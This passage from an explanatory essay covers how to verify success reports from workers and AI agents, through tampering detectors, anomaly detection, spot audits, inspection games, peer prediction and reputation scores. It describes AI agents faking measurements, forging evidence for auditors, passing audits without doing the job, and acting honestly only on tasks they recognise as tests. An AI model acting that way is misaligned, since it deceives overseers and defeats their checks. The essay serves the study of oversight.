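People could make harder examples by tampering with the vault themselves and recording the truth. But a reporter could do well on these by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that depended on physics no human understood.

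In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announces $274,000 in awards and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. In one proposal, a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator would then suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator would keep answering "stolen", so training could penalise sudden switches. The centre's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to switch suddenly too.

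These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely. A method that fails in the worst imaginable case might still work on most real systems, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, adapted the vault for an experiment with language models. In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list inside a short computer program, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still in it: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the program removes the diamond, leaves a rock that is just as hard, and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still there.

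The other datasets include code that passes its tests but doesn't work correctly, and stories about an AI that may forge evidence for an auditor.

The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to use its internal activity to distinguish real successes from faked ones. They had a trusted set of simple cases without tampering. For the harder cases, the detection methods received the measurements but not what had actually happened.

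One method trains a simple classifier to detect tampering, using cases where the tampering only partly worked. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The classifier learns how the model's internal activity differs in such cases, then looks for the same signs when all three measurements agree. On the roof, the equivalent would be to study jobs where the photo showed a new filter but the pressure reading hadn't changed.

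On most of the datasets, some of the methods beat simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance. On the code that passes its tests, the simple baselines beat the methods. The researchers created the faked successes themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, so the results can't show how well the methods would catch an agent that had learned to avoid detection. Methods that learn from partly successful tampering also need some of it to fail visibly, so they would have no examples to learn from if a technician always faked the photo and the pressure reading together.

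Another approach needs no examples of tampering at all. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) takes readings of a model's internal activity on easy, trusted questions and then measures how far its activity on a new question departs from them:

distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the list of readings for the new question, *μ* is the average list for the trusted questions, and Σ describes how the readings normally vary together. A departure from the average counts for more in a reading that is usually steady. A large distance suggests that an overseer shouldn't trust the answer.

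Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors of this general kind. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked well across all the models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

Unusual activity can occur without tampering. A robot on an unfamiliar roof might set off the alarm while doing the job properly, so an alarm is a reason to look at the filter rather than a reason to reject the report.

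## Spot audits: how many, which tasks and what they deter

An odd pressure reading or an uncertain verdict from a judge can be a reason to send somebody to the roof, but each visit costs about $60, so the manager can check only some filter changes. A spot audit is an independent check of a sample of tasks against physical ground truth. She might use audits to estimate how many success reports are false, to catch particular false reports, or to deter workers from sending them. The number of audits she needs depends heavily on her goal.

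### How many audits

Suppose a share *f* of the success reports are false, and the manager audits *n* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of being true, so the chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, she needs to bring that figure down to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share of success reports that are false | Audits needed | Cost at $60 each |
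|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1,740 |
| 2.5% (45 of 1,784, as in the McSense photos) | 118 | $7,080 |
| 1% | 299 | $17,940 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the false-claim rate when audits find nothing wrong. If 299 random audits are all clean, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After only 29 clean audits, the rate could still be nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean audits is 3/*n*.

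Auditors can also miss false reports. If an auditor recognises a false report only 90% of the time, *f* in the formula becomes 0.9*f*, and the number of audits needed rises from 299 to 332.

Estimating the rate of false reports, *f*, takes many more audits than finding one false report. With *n* audits, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). If 10% of the reports are false, 29 audits give a margin of about 11 percentage points, which is nearly useless. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 865 audits.

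Random audits are also a poor way to catch individual false reports. Checking 118 of the McSense photos at random would have exposed, on average, three of the 45 fakes. To catch most false reports, the manager has to check most tasks or find a way to pick out the suspicious ones.

All of this assumes that the worker can't tell which tasks will be audited, so the auditor should draw the sample after the reports arrive. A technician who knows in the morning that an inspector will visit the third roof that afternoon will do a good job on that roof, and the inspection will reveal little about his work on the others.

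### When honesty pays

Audits can affect far more reports than they check, because a worker who might be audited has a reason to do every job properly. Suppose a company pays *w* for a shelf check, and doing it honestly costs the worker *c* in time and effort. An honest worker gains *w* − *c*. A worker who fakes the check saves the effort but runs a risk. If the company audits a share *q* of the tasks and an audit exposes a fake with probability *d*, the chance of getting caught is *qd*. A worker who is caught loses the pay and also pays a fine *F*, so faking gains *w* − *qd*(*w* + *F*) on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

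*q* · *d* · (*w* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

If the task pays $5, the effort is worth $3 and audits expose 90% of fakes, then without a fine the company has to audit 67% of the tasks. With a fine of $45, it has to audit only 7%.

Large fines are hard to collect, which limits their use as a cheap substitute for audits. Someone who earns $5 a task can abandon the account rather than pay $45, unless the company holds a deposit like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose. Fines also fall on honest people when auditors make mistakes. If an audit wrongly condemns honest work with probability *a*, the condition becomes *q*(*d* − *a*)(*w* + *F*) ≥ *c*. With *a* at 5%, the company still has to audit only about 7% of the tasks. An honest worker then loses an average of 18 cents a task, but the loss comes as an occasional $50 penalty for work they actually did.

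The condition also assumes that people treat cheating as a calculation about money. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, let participants in a laboratory steal from each other's earnings under different combinations of fines and detection rates. Comparing groups, they found that people stole more as the deterrents got stronger, except when the deterrents were very strong. Some participants, whom they call selfish, responded as the theory predicts. Generalising from a laboratory game with small sums is risky, but a company that introduces a small fine and a few audits shouldn't assume they will help.

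### The inspection game

The company has its own temptation. Once its audits have made everyone honest, they find nothing and seem like a waste of money. If it stops auditing, faking becomes profitable again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a simple version with these payoffs, described here in terms of a worker and a manager:

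| | Manager audits | Manager doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker fakes the task | Worker −1, manager 1 | Worker 2, manager −2 |
| Worker does the task | Worker 0, manager −1 | Worker 0, manager 0 |

In every cell, one of the two would do better by switching, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In the stable outcome, both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by switching. If the worker fakes with probability *p*, the manager gets 2*p* − 1 on average from auditing and −2*p* from not auditing. These are equal when *p* is 1/4. If the manager audits with probability *q*, the worker gets 2 − 3*q* on average from faking, which equals the payoff from honesty when *q* is 2/3.

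Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the worker loses 4 instead of 1 when caught, the manager needs to audit only a third of the time, but the worker still fakes a quarter of the tasks. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the political scientist George Tsebelis was the first to apply this reasoning to crime, and he concluded that heavier penalties reduce law enforcement rather than crime. The conclusion changes if the inspector keeps the fine, as in the more general version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, because a larger fine then makes inspection more worthwhile and violations rarer.

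Experiments support only part of the prediction. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) divided 196 people into inspectors and people who could steal from each other. Heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as predicted, but also to less stealing. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) ran an experiment with 200 people in which inspectors were given stronger reasons to inspect. The theory predicts less stealing and no change in inspections. Stealing fell, but inspections rose. People seem to respond to their own incentives as well as to what they expect from the other side.

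A manager can escape the cycle by committing in advance to a random audit schedule and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) applies it to an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Suppose the manager can do only one audit in ten jobs, and a technician who is caught loses as much as one successful fake would have gained. The best schedule gives each of the first nine jobs a 1 in 11 chance of being audited, and the last job a 2 in 11 chance. If she commits to this schedule, the technician has no reason to cheat while the audit is still to come.

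If the manager audits exactly one job in each batch of ten, a technician who sees the audit on the second job can safely fake the other eight. She can avoid this by making a separate random draw for every job, so that an audit today doesn't make one tomorrow any less likely. Her costs then become less predictable. With a 10% chance of an audit on each of 100 jobs, she will usually pay for between 4 and 16 audits.

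### Digging up village roads

The most informative field test of audits took place in Indonesia in 2003 and 2004. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, and an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, selected by randomly choosing whole subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

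To find out how much had actually been spent on building the roads, Olken sent separate teams of engineers to inspect them after construction. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and measured the layers. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some sand and gravel is always lost, even in honest construction, so Olken also had four 60-metre test roads built and measured the loss.

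In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was slightly larger and passed the threshold when Olken included culverts and other small structures. The villages reported prices accurately, but claimed materials and labour they had not used, which accounted for the missing money.

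The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Some villages had an audit during construction, when the auditors could still correct problems, while others had one only after the engineers had measured the road. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. An audit deters only if it leads to a penalty, and these audits seldom produced evidence that would justify one. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure such as missing receipts. In the deterrence condition, *q* was 1 but *d* was probably much smaller. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimates that certain audits would cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

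Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, relative to other households. The average likelihood for all households was 30%. Officials could also have hired relatives to get better work, but Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation.

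### Photographing teachers

Another experiment replaced occasional audits with a daily record. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied small, single-teacher informal schools in rural Rajasthan. Before the experiment, unannounced visitors found the teacher absent 44% of the time. Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the schools, gave 57 randomly chosen schools cameras with tamper-proof clocks. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

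These teachers earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 rupees for every valid day after the tenth. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees. Seva Mandir reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but dismissed no one during the study.

Over 30 months, monthly unannounced visits found 21% of teachers absent in the schools with cameras and 42% in the comparison schools. Pupils' test scores also rose, so the teachers weren't just turning up for the photos. After four years the effect was smaller but still substantial, with 28% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 39% in the others.

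The bonus payments seem to have mattered more than the cameras. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer earn a bonus by attending in its last few days, even though the camera was still recording. These teachers became more likely to attend on the first day of the next month, when the count restarted. Teachers who were already earning the bonus showed no similar jump. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the payments alone can explain the difference between the two groups of schools.

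The unannounced visits also served as spot audits of the photographs. The researchers had both a visit and camera data for the same day in 1,337 cases, and the two agreed in 80% of them. In 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photos didn't meet the requirements, so an honest teacher could lose a day's bonus. In the other 7%, the photos were valid but the visitor found the school closed. In more than half of these, the teacher appeared in photos taken before and after but was missing in the middle of the day, an absence the researchers would not have found without the visit.

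### When supervisors excuse absences

Similar schemes later tried within government services had less lasting effects. Gaduh, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Performance Pay Enhance Social Accountability?*, tested several schemes in 270 remote primary schools in Indonesia. In one, teachers took timestamped selfies at the start and end of each day, and a committee of parents and other villagers checked the records every month. Absences reduced a government allowance as large as the teacher's base salary. Among teachers with this allowance at stake, attendance in the first year was 8 percentage points higher than in schools without a scheme. By the second year the difference had disappeared, although pupils still scored higher on tests.

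Gaduh and colleagues suggest that headmasters became more willing to supply excuses that protected teachers' allowances. In another group of schools, the allowance depended on the committee's overall rating of each teacher. Committees there were more likely to report that the school had pressed them for higher scores, and the ratings they gave rose over time even though teachers' attendance did not improve significantly.

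*Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) reports that monitoring nurses' attendance at public clinics in India was extremely effective at first, when the government penalised the worst absentees. The local health administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after 18 months the scheme had no effect. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors quickly undermine such schemes if they have any discretion in applying them.

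The nurses' attendance records could therefore be accurate and still have no effect. Every excuse makes a penalty for a false report or an absence less likely. Eleme's couriers could likewise override VALID's warnings without a penalty. A platform that audits its workers needs to know who can cancel a penalty, how often they do so and whether they gain from it. A regional manager with a target for completed tasks, for instance, has a reason to accept excuses.

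### Choosing which tasks to audit

Most of the budget for random audits goes to checking honest reports. Targeted audits check reports that seem more likely to be false, for example because a success judge's verdict was uncertain, a location log was missing or another worker's report conflicted with the one being checked. A company can also target the tasks where a false report would do the most harm.

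Suppose a company receives 1,000 success reports, of which 50 are false. Its software flags 100 reports as suspicious, and 30 of those are false. If the company can audit only 100 reports, auditing the flagged ones will catch 30 false reports, while auditing 100 at random would catch 5 on average.

But the company can't use the result to estimate the false-claim rate, because 30% of the audited reports are false, compared with 5% of all reports. It also has no information about the 20 false reports it didn't audit. If it uses the results to improve its software, the software will get better at recognising the kinds of cheating it already flags, but not other kinds. The same problem affects the proposal to check doubtful McSense photos only when they came from high earners, since a fake from a low earner would never enter the records.

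The company can correct the bias if it also audits some of the unflagged reports at random.

| | Reports | False | Audits | False reports found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 40 | 0.9 |

The auditors find about 19 false reports in 100 audits, but each audit has to be weighted by the number of reports it represents. They audit 60 of the 100 flagged reports, so each of those audits represents 100/60 = 1.7 reports. They audit 40 of the 900 unflagged reports, so each of those represents 900/40 = 22.5. With these weights, the estimate is 30 flagged and 20 unflagged false reports, or 50 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 5%.

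This estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one month. For example, it is 3% if the 40 unflagged audits find no false reports and 7.5% if they find two. A company that mainly wants to know its false-claim rate should therefore put more of its audits into the unflagged group, even though most of those audits will find nothing.

Targeting can also weaken deterrence. A worker who learns which features of a report the software flags can avoid them and face almost no risk of an audit. Keeping a minimum audit rate for every task limits this. With the earlier figures of $5 in pay, $3 in effort and a $45 fine, the minimum would be 7%, which would leave only 30 of the 100 audits for targeting.

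### Planting tasks with known answers

The company can also assign a task whose answer it already knows. An employee might photograph a supermarket shelf, and the company then pays ten workers to report what is on it. One visit tests all ten workers, while a normal audit takes a visit for each task.

A planted task can also be impossible. The manager could ask for a filter change in a unit whose filter she has permanently removed, or ask a robot to collect a parcel that isn't there. The only honest report is that the task failed, so every report of success is false. She can therefore measure how often failures are reported as successes without tracking down every real failure. The researchers who gave AI agents broken tools and asked for missing files used the same method with software tasks.

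The results apply only to the kind of failure she planted. An agent may admit that a parcel is missing but not notice that a filter is loose. The state of the world can also change between the manager's check and the worker's visit. If a shop assistant restocks the shelf in that time, an honest worker's report will look false. Jobs that change the world are also hard to reuse, because once one technician has fitted a filter, the next has nothing to do.

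A planted task also fails as a test if the worker recognises it. A request to photograph an ordinary shelf is unlikely to raise suspicion, but a request to service a unit that has no filter may look strange. AI agents are easier to test in bulk than people, because the manager can run the same planted task on many copies. But an agent that can tell planted tasks from real ones could report honestly only on the planted ones. Hidden spot audits of real tasks would help to reveal this, since the rate of false reports for similar failures should be about the same in both.

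### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent

The sample sizes don't depend on why a report is false, so they apply to AI agents as well as people. The main complication is that an agent can change overnight. 299 clean audits show that an agent's false-claim rate is probably below 1%, but only for that version of the agent on that mix of tasks. Auditors have to start again when the agent gets a new model or gripper, although the old results may still give them some idea of what to expect.

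Deterrence is less straightforward, because an agent has no wages to lose and saves no effort by skipping a task. "Penalty" could mean at least three things.

**A training signal.** Developers can lower an agent's reward when an audit exposes a false report. Suppose an agent has failed a task. An accepted claim of success earns a reward *b*, an admission of failure earns *h*, and a claim that an audit exposes costs *F*. By the same reasoning as before, an admission earns at least as much on average when

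*q* · *d* · (*b* + *F*) ≥ *b* − *h*.

An agent gains from faking by keeping the reward it would give up by admitting failure, rather than by saving effort as a worker would. If the reward for success, *b*, is 1, the reward for admitting failure, *h*, is 0, and developers audit 5% of claims and catch 90% of the false ones they audit, the penalty has to be about 21 times the reward for success. Raising *h* to 0.5 cuts that to about 10 times. Developers can't raise *h* much further without making failure too attractive, as happened when Bottman and Oblomkov's models called correct programs buggy.

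This kind of training works through penalties that actually occur, whereas human workers can respond to a fine they have only heard about. At these audit rates, an agent that makes eight false claims in a row has a 69% chance of earning the full reward for all of them. Training would reinforce false claims most of the time and occasionally penalize one heavily. Developers can avoid much of this problem by training in simulation, where a program can check every claim at almost no cost, and using physical audits to test whether the agent is also honest on real tasks.

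After a failed audit, the manager can restrict an agent's permissions, for example by blocking orders above $50 or requiring a person to confirm its reports. These restrictions limit the damage from false reports even if they don't deter the agent from making them.

The penalty might also deter the agent if it takes future permissions into account. A deployed model whose weights no longer change can't learn from the penalty the way a person does, unless the record enters its instructions or memory. It could still respond to a warning about audits. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested behaved differently depending on what they had learned about the grader, so a belief about audits could plausibly change an agent's reports. But written warnings had little apparent effect on the simulated robots in VIGIL and RoboARCade, and nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about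 random physical audits works better.

The company that runs the agent does respond to money, so the original argument applies best to it. Suppose an operator changes 10,000 filters a year and sends 500 false reports. Better cameras would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 250 of them, so they are worth buying if each false report costs the operator at least $80 on average. If customers audit 10% of the jobs and detect 90% of the false reports they check, each detected report has to cost the operator about $890 in refunds and penalties to reach that average. That is a lot for a filter change, but an operator with thousands of jobs can't easily abandon its account to avoid the penalty.

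The inspection game also applies more to the operator than to the agent. An operator can work out its customers' audit rate and spend just enough on honesty, while an agent with fixed weights doesn't adjust its strategy to how they audit. Customers have an advantage over the human inspectors in these studies because they can have software choose audits at random and charge the penalty automatically, so nobody gets used to granting exemptions. They would still need an appeals process for honest operators, and whoever runs it would have some of the discretion that undermined the scheme for nurses.

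If the company that relies on the reports also runs the robots, a penalty only moves money from one of its departments to another. Its managers may then have more to gain from a low reported failure rate than from an accurate one.

### Training an agent to pass the audit

Training on audit results rewards an agent for passing the audit, which isn't always the same as doing the job. In the Indian schools, some teachers met the requirement for two photographs but left the school between them. An agent could develop a similar habit without planning to cheat. If auditors check a filter's size and the direction of its arrow but never whether it sits tightly in its rails, training will reward a loose filter as much as a tight one, and a loose one may take less time to install.

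The agent could also learn to be honest only where audits happen. If auditors visited only roofs near the office to save on travel costs, false reports from distant roofs would never lower the reward. Training could then reduce false reports nearby and leave them unchanged elsewhere, so audits would find a lower rate of false reports even though most of them remained.

As with sensors, one safeguard is to keep some audits out of training. In Olken's experiment, the threat of an audit came from government auditors, but separate engineers measured the roads, using core samples that village officials had no reason to expect. A robot company could similarly train on routine inspections and send a different team to take a random sample of filters out of their slots. If the routine inspections show false reports falling from 10% to 1%, but the other team still finds 6%, the training has probably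 taught the agent to pass the routine inspection. If the company then used the second team's findings as a reward, it would lose its only independent measure.

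## Repeated tasks, compared reports and reputation scores

Trusted inspectors are expensive, so platforms also try to check workers by giving several of them the same task and comparing their reports, or by keeping a reputation score for each worker.

### Giving one task to several workers

The 2013 work that Tong and colleagues list as the field's first on quality control is GeoTruCrowd, by Leyla Kazemi, Cyrus Shahabi and Lei Chen. Each worker has a reputation *r*, the probability that the worker does a task correctly, and each task has a confidence threshold. If no nearby worker's reputation reaches the threshold, the platform looks for a group whose majority is likely enough to be right. For a group *Q* of *n* workers, that probability is

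P(majority right) = Σ ∏ⱼ∈A *r*ⱼ ∏ⱼ∉A (1 − *r*ⱼ),

where the sum covers every subset *A* of *Q* with more than *n*/2 members. Each *A* is one possible set of workers who get the answer right. University of Southern California's *Spatial Crowdsourcing with Trustworthy Query Answering*, a patent application for the scheme, gives the example of three workers with reputations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.74.

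If three workers are each right with probability 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. At least two are therefore right with probability 0.896, so the group can take a task with a threshold of 0.85, though none of them could take it alone.

That figure averages over unanimous and split votes, which differ greatly in reliability. The three workers agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one worker. A split vote is therefore a good reason to send an inspector. Adding weaker workers can also lower accuracy. If two workers who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 80% of the time, their majority is right only 74% of the time.

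GeoTruCrowd assumes that every task is an equally difficult yes-or-no question, such as whether a photo shows a particular building. It suits a shelf check better than a filter change, because three technicians can't each change the same filter. Two of them would have to inspect the third's work, at $60 a visit.

Using several workers per task also leaves fewer for other tasks. Finding the assignment that completes the most tasks takes too long, so the inventors tested approximations. A simple method assigned 40% fewer tasks than a slow search. A version of it that favoured small groups and nearby workers assigned about as many as the slow search, with half the travel.

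### When workers make the same mistake

The formula multiplies the workers' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. For example, if someone has swapped the labels on two rooftop units, three careful inspectors will all examine the wrong filter, and their reports will agree.

Suppose each worker is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors are shared. On 10% of tasks, something misleads the whole group. On the other 90%, each worker errs independently with probability 1/9, so each worker's overall error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The majority of three workers is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.966 = 0.87. Adding more workers cannot raise this above 0.90, because the whole group is wrong on the other 10% of tasks.

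| Number of workers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Agents that run on the same model share far more than half of their errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve claims, solutions to math problems, and computer programs. They estimated how closely the models' tendencies to err matched, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated runs of one model, the median was 1.00 and the average 0.84, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

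Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if such models are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

Another way to express the problem is to count how many independent voters a group is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, *n* voters are worth

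*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. Unlimited judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

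Agents that discuss their answers agree more, but they don't become more independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered its answer separately. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which part of a system had caused a failure. On a trading benchmark, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models when agents read each other's self-assessments before voting. A platform should therefore collect every report before any worker can see the others.

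### Choosing a different model as the checker

Using two different models seems an obvious remedy, but it may help less than choosing a more accurate one. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs drawn from 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each checker accepts 15% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both accept from 6.8% to 5.6%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving the checkers so that each accepts only 10% of false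 claims would reduce that share to 4.2%. In the measured results, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the truth. The manager could ask two checkers to judge each of two statements separately, "the panel is shut" and "the panel is open". If both checkers accept both statements, they must have made an error together. But if the panel is open and both accept only "shut", the manager can't tell their answers from correct ones.

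These studies used text, so they can't show how closely robots' errors match. Robots on different roofs take different photos, which should make some of their errors independent. But a model that mistakes a vacuumed filter for a new one could make that mistake on every roof.

### Paying workers to agree

Comparing reports can also give workers a reason to do the task. Peer prediction pays workers according to how their reports compare with other people's, so it doesn't require a known correct answer. In the simplest version, two workers check the same shelf and earn a bonus if their answers match. If one worker expects the other to visit the shop and report honestly, visiting is the best way to match. But the two can also earn the bonus every time by both reporting "in stock" without visiting.

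Newer versions subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose half of all shelves are in stock and workers who visit are right 80% of the time. Two honest workers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The agreement expected by chance is 0.50, so each scores 0.18. Workers who always report "in stock" match every time, but they would also be expected to match every time by chance, so they score zero.

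Workers can still cheat under this version if they all base their reports on something else they can see without doing the task. For example, they could report "in stock" for shops with even street numbers and "out of stock" for the rest.

| What all the workers do | Chance of matching | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the shop and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always report "in stock" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
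| Report according to the street number | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The street number has nothing to do with the shelf, but using it earns the workers almost three times the honest score and saves them the trip. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every scheme of this kind that relies only on the workers' reports has the same weakness in some settings, if the operator doesn't know in advance what pattern honest reports should follow.

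### Why peer prediction can require more spot checks

Spot checks should help, because a street number won't match what an inspector finds. Gao and colleagues compared two ways to pay for the reports that nobody checks: peer prediction and a flat payment. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A worker can visit the shop at a cost *c*, or use a free signal that all the workers share.
2. The company checks each report with probability *p*. When it does, a worker who visited earns *D* more on average than one who didn't.
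3. With flat pay, the choice to visit affects only the worker's effort and the result of a check. Visiting pays when *pD* is at least *c*, whatever the other workers do.
4. With peer prediction, a worker who starts visiting while everyone else uses the free signal no longer matches them and loses pay on unchecked reports. The company therefore needs at least as many checks to draw that worker away.
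5. The company could instead try to make honesty more profitable for the whole group. But if the free signal earns the group more on unchecked reports, the checks have to make up for that as well as for the cost of visiting.
6. In both cases, peer prediction needs at least as many checks as flat pay.

Suppose a visit costs the worker $3 and *D* is $10. With flat pay, the company has to check 30% of reports. If it instead pays $20 times the peer-prediction score for each unchecked report, honest workers earn $3.60 per unchecked report and those who use the street number earn $10. The company then has to check 57% of reports to make honesty the better choice for the group.

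The result depends on several assumptions. Workers share a free signal, and coordinating on it would earn them more than honesty even if visits cost nothing. They care about average earnings and use the same strategy for every task. The company chooses its checks without regard to what the reports contain, and counts checking as its only cost. That last assumption fits the paper's main example, students who earn marks for grading each other's essays, better than it fits a company that pays in cash.

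Gao and colleagues also set a demanding standard: honesty must be the best outcome for the workers, not merely a stable one. Peer prediction could still work among strangers who never think of using the street number. Several experiments with people produced honest reports, but another produced collusion.

Copies of one AI model may not need to agree on a signal, because they are likely to make the same guess from the same task description. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction for evaluating and training language models and reports that the method resists deception. However, its theorems cover only a single model that deceives alone, and a fleet of robots running one model is closer to a case of collusion.

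### What a good reputation can hide

A reputation score averages a worker's past jobs, but the worker can choose which jobs to fake. A technician who changes 49 filters and fakes the 50th has a score of 98%. If the 50th was the only job that required a long drive, the score is almost useless for predicting whether the technician will do the next job that requires one. The students who faked photos in the McSense study also submitted many genuine ones.

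*Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats reputation as an asset that its owner can either keep or cash in by cheating. Suppose a good score earns a technician an extra $2 a job for the next 100 jobs, so losing it would cost $200. If faking one job saves $15 and carries a 10% risk of losing the score, the expected loss is $20, and the technician is better off doing the job honestly. But if the technician can open a new account and rebuild the score in ten jobs, losing it costs only $20. The expected loss is then $2, which is less than the $15 saved by faking the job.

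Some platforms may strengthen this temptation. Tong and colleagues describe schemes that pay workers more when their reputation is high and nothing when it is low, so anyone with a bad score has a reason to start again under a new name.

The score may also be wrong. The GeoTruCrowd patent application suggests deriving it from a worker's past answers. If the platform grades those answers against the majority's, a worker who correctly contradicts a mistaken majority loses reputation. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Tarable, Nordio and colleagues, 2014) found that even very inaccurate scores greatly improved results when the platform used them to assign tasks. When the platform used them to decide whose answer to believe, results quickly got worse as the scores became less accurate. A platform with rough scores should therefore use them mainly to assign work.

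### One owner with many accounts

If one person controls all three accounts that report on a shelf, the platform counts one opinion three times. The same person can use extra accounts to write good reviews.

Fake reviewers may already outnumber real ones in ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where AI agents can register and clients can rate them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied it on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until mid-May. They flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to groups of accounts under common control. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% to 87% of the rated agents had no valid feedback left.

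The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can use another account. Building or ruining an agent's reputation typically cost less than six cents. Few reviews referred to a verifiable transaction, so a reviewer didn't need to have hired the agent.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to the person responsible for it, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. This would make fake reviews harder to produce, but an owner could still pay other people to register accounts.

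### An old name on a new model

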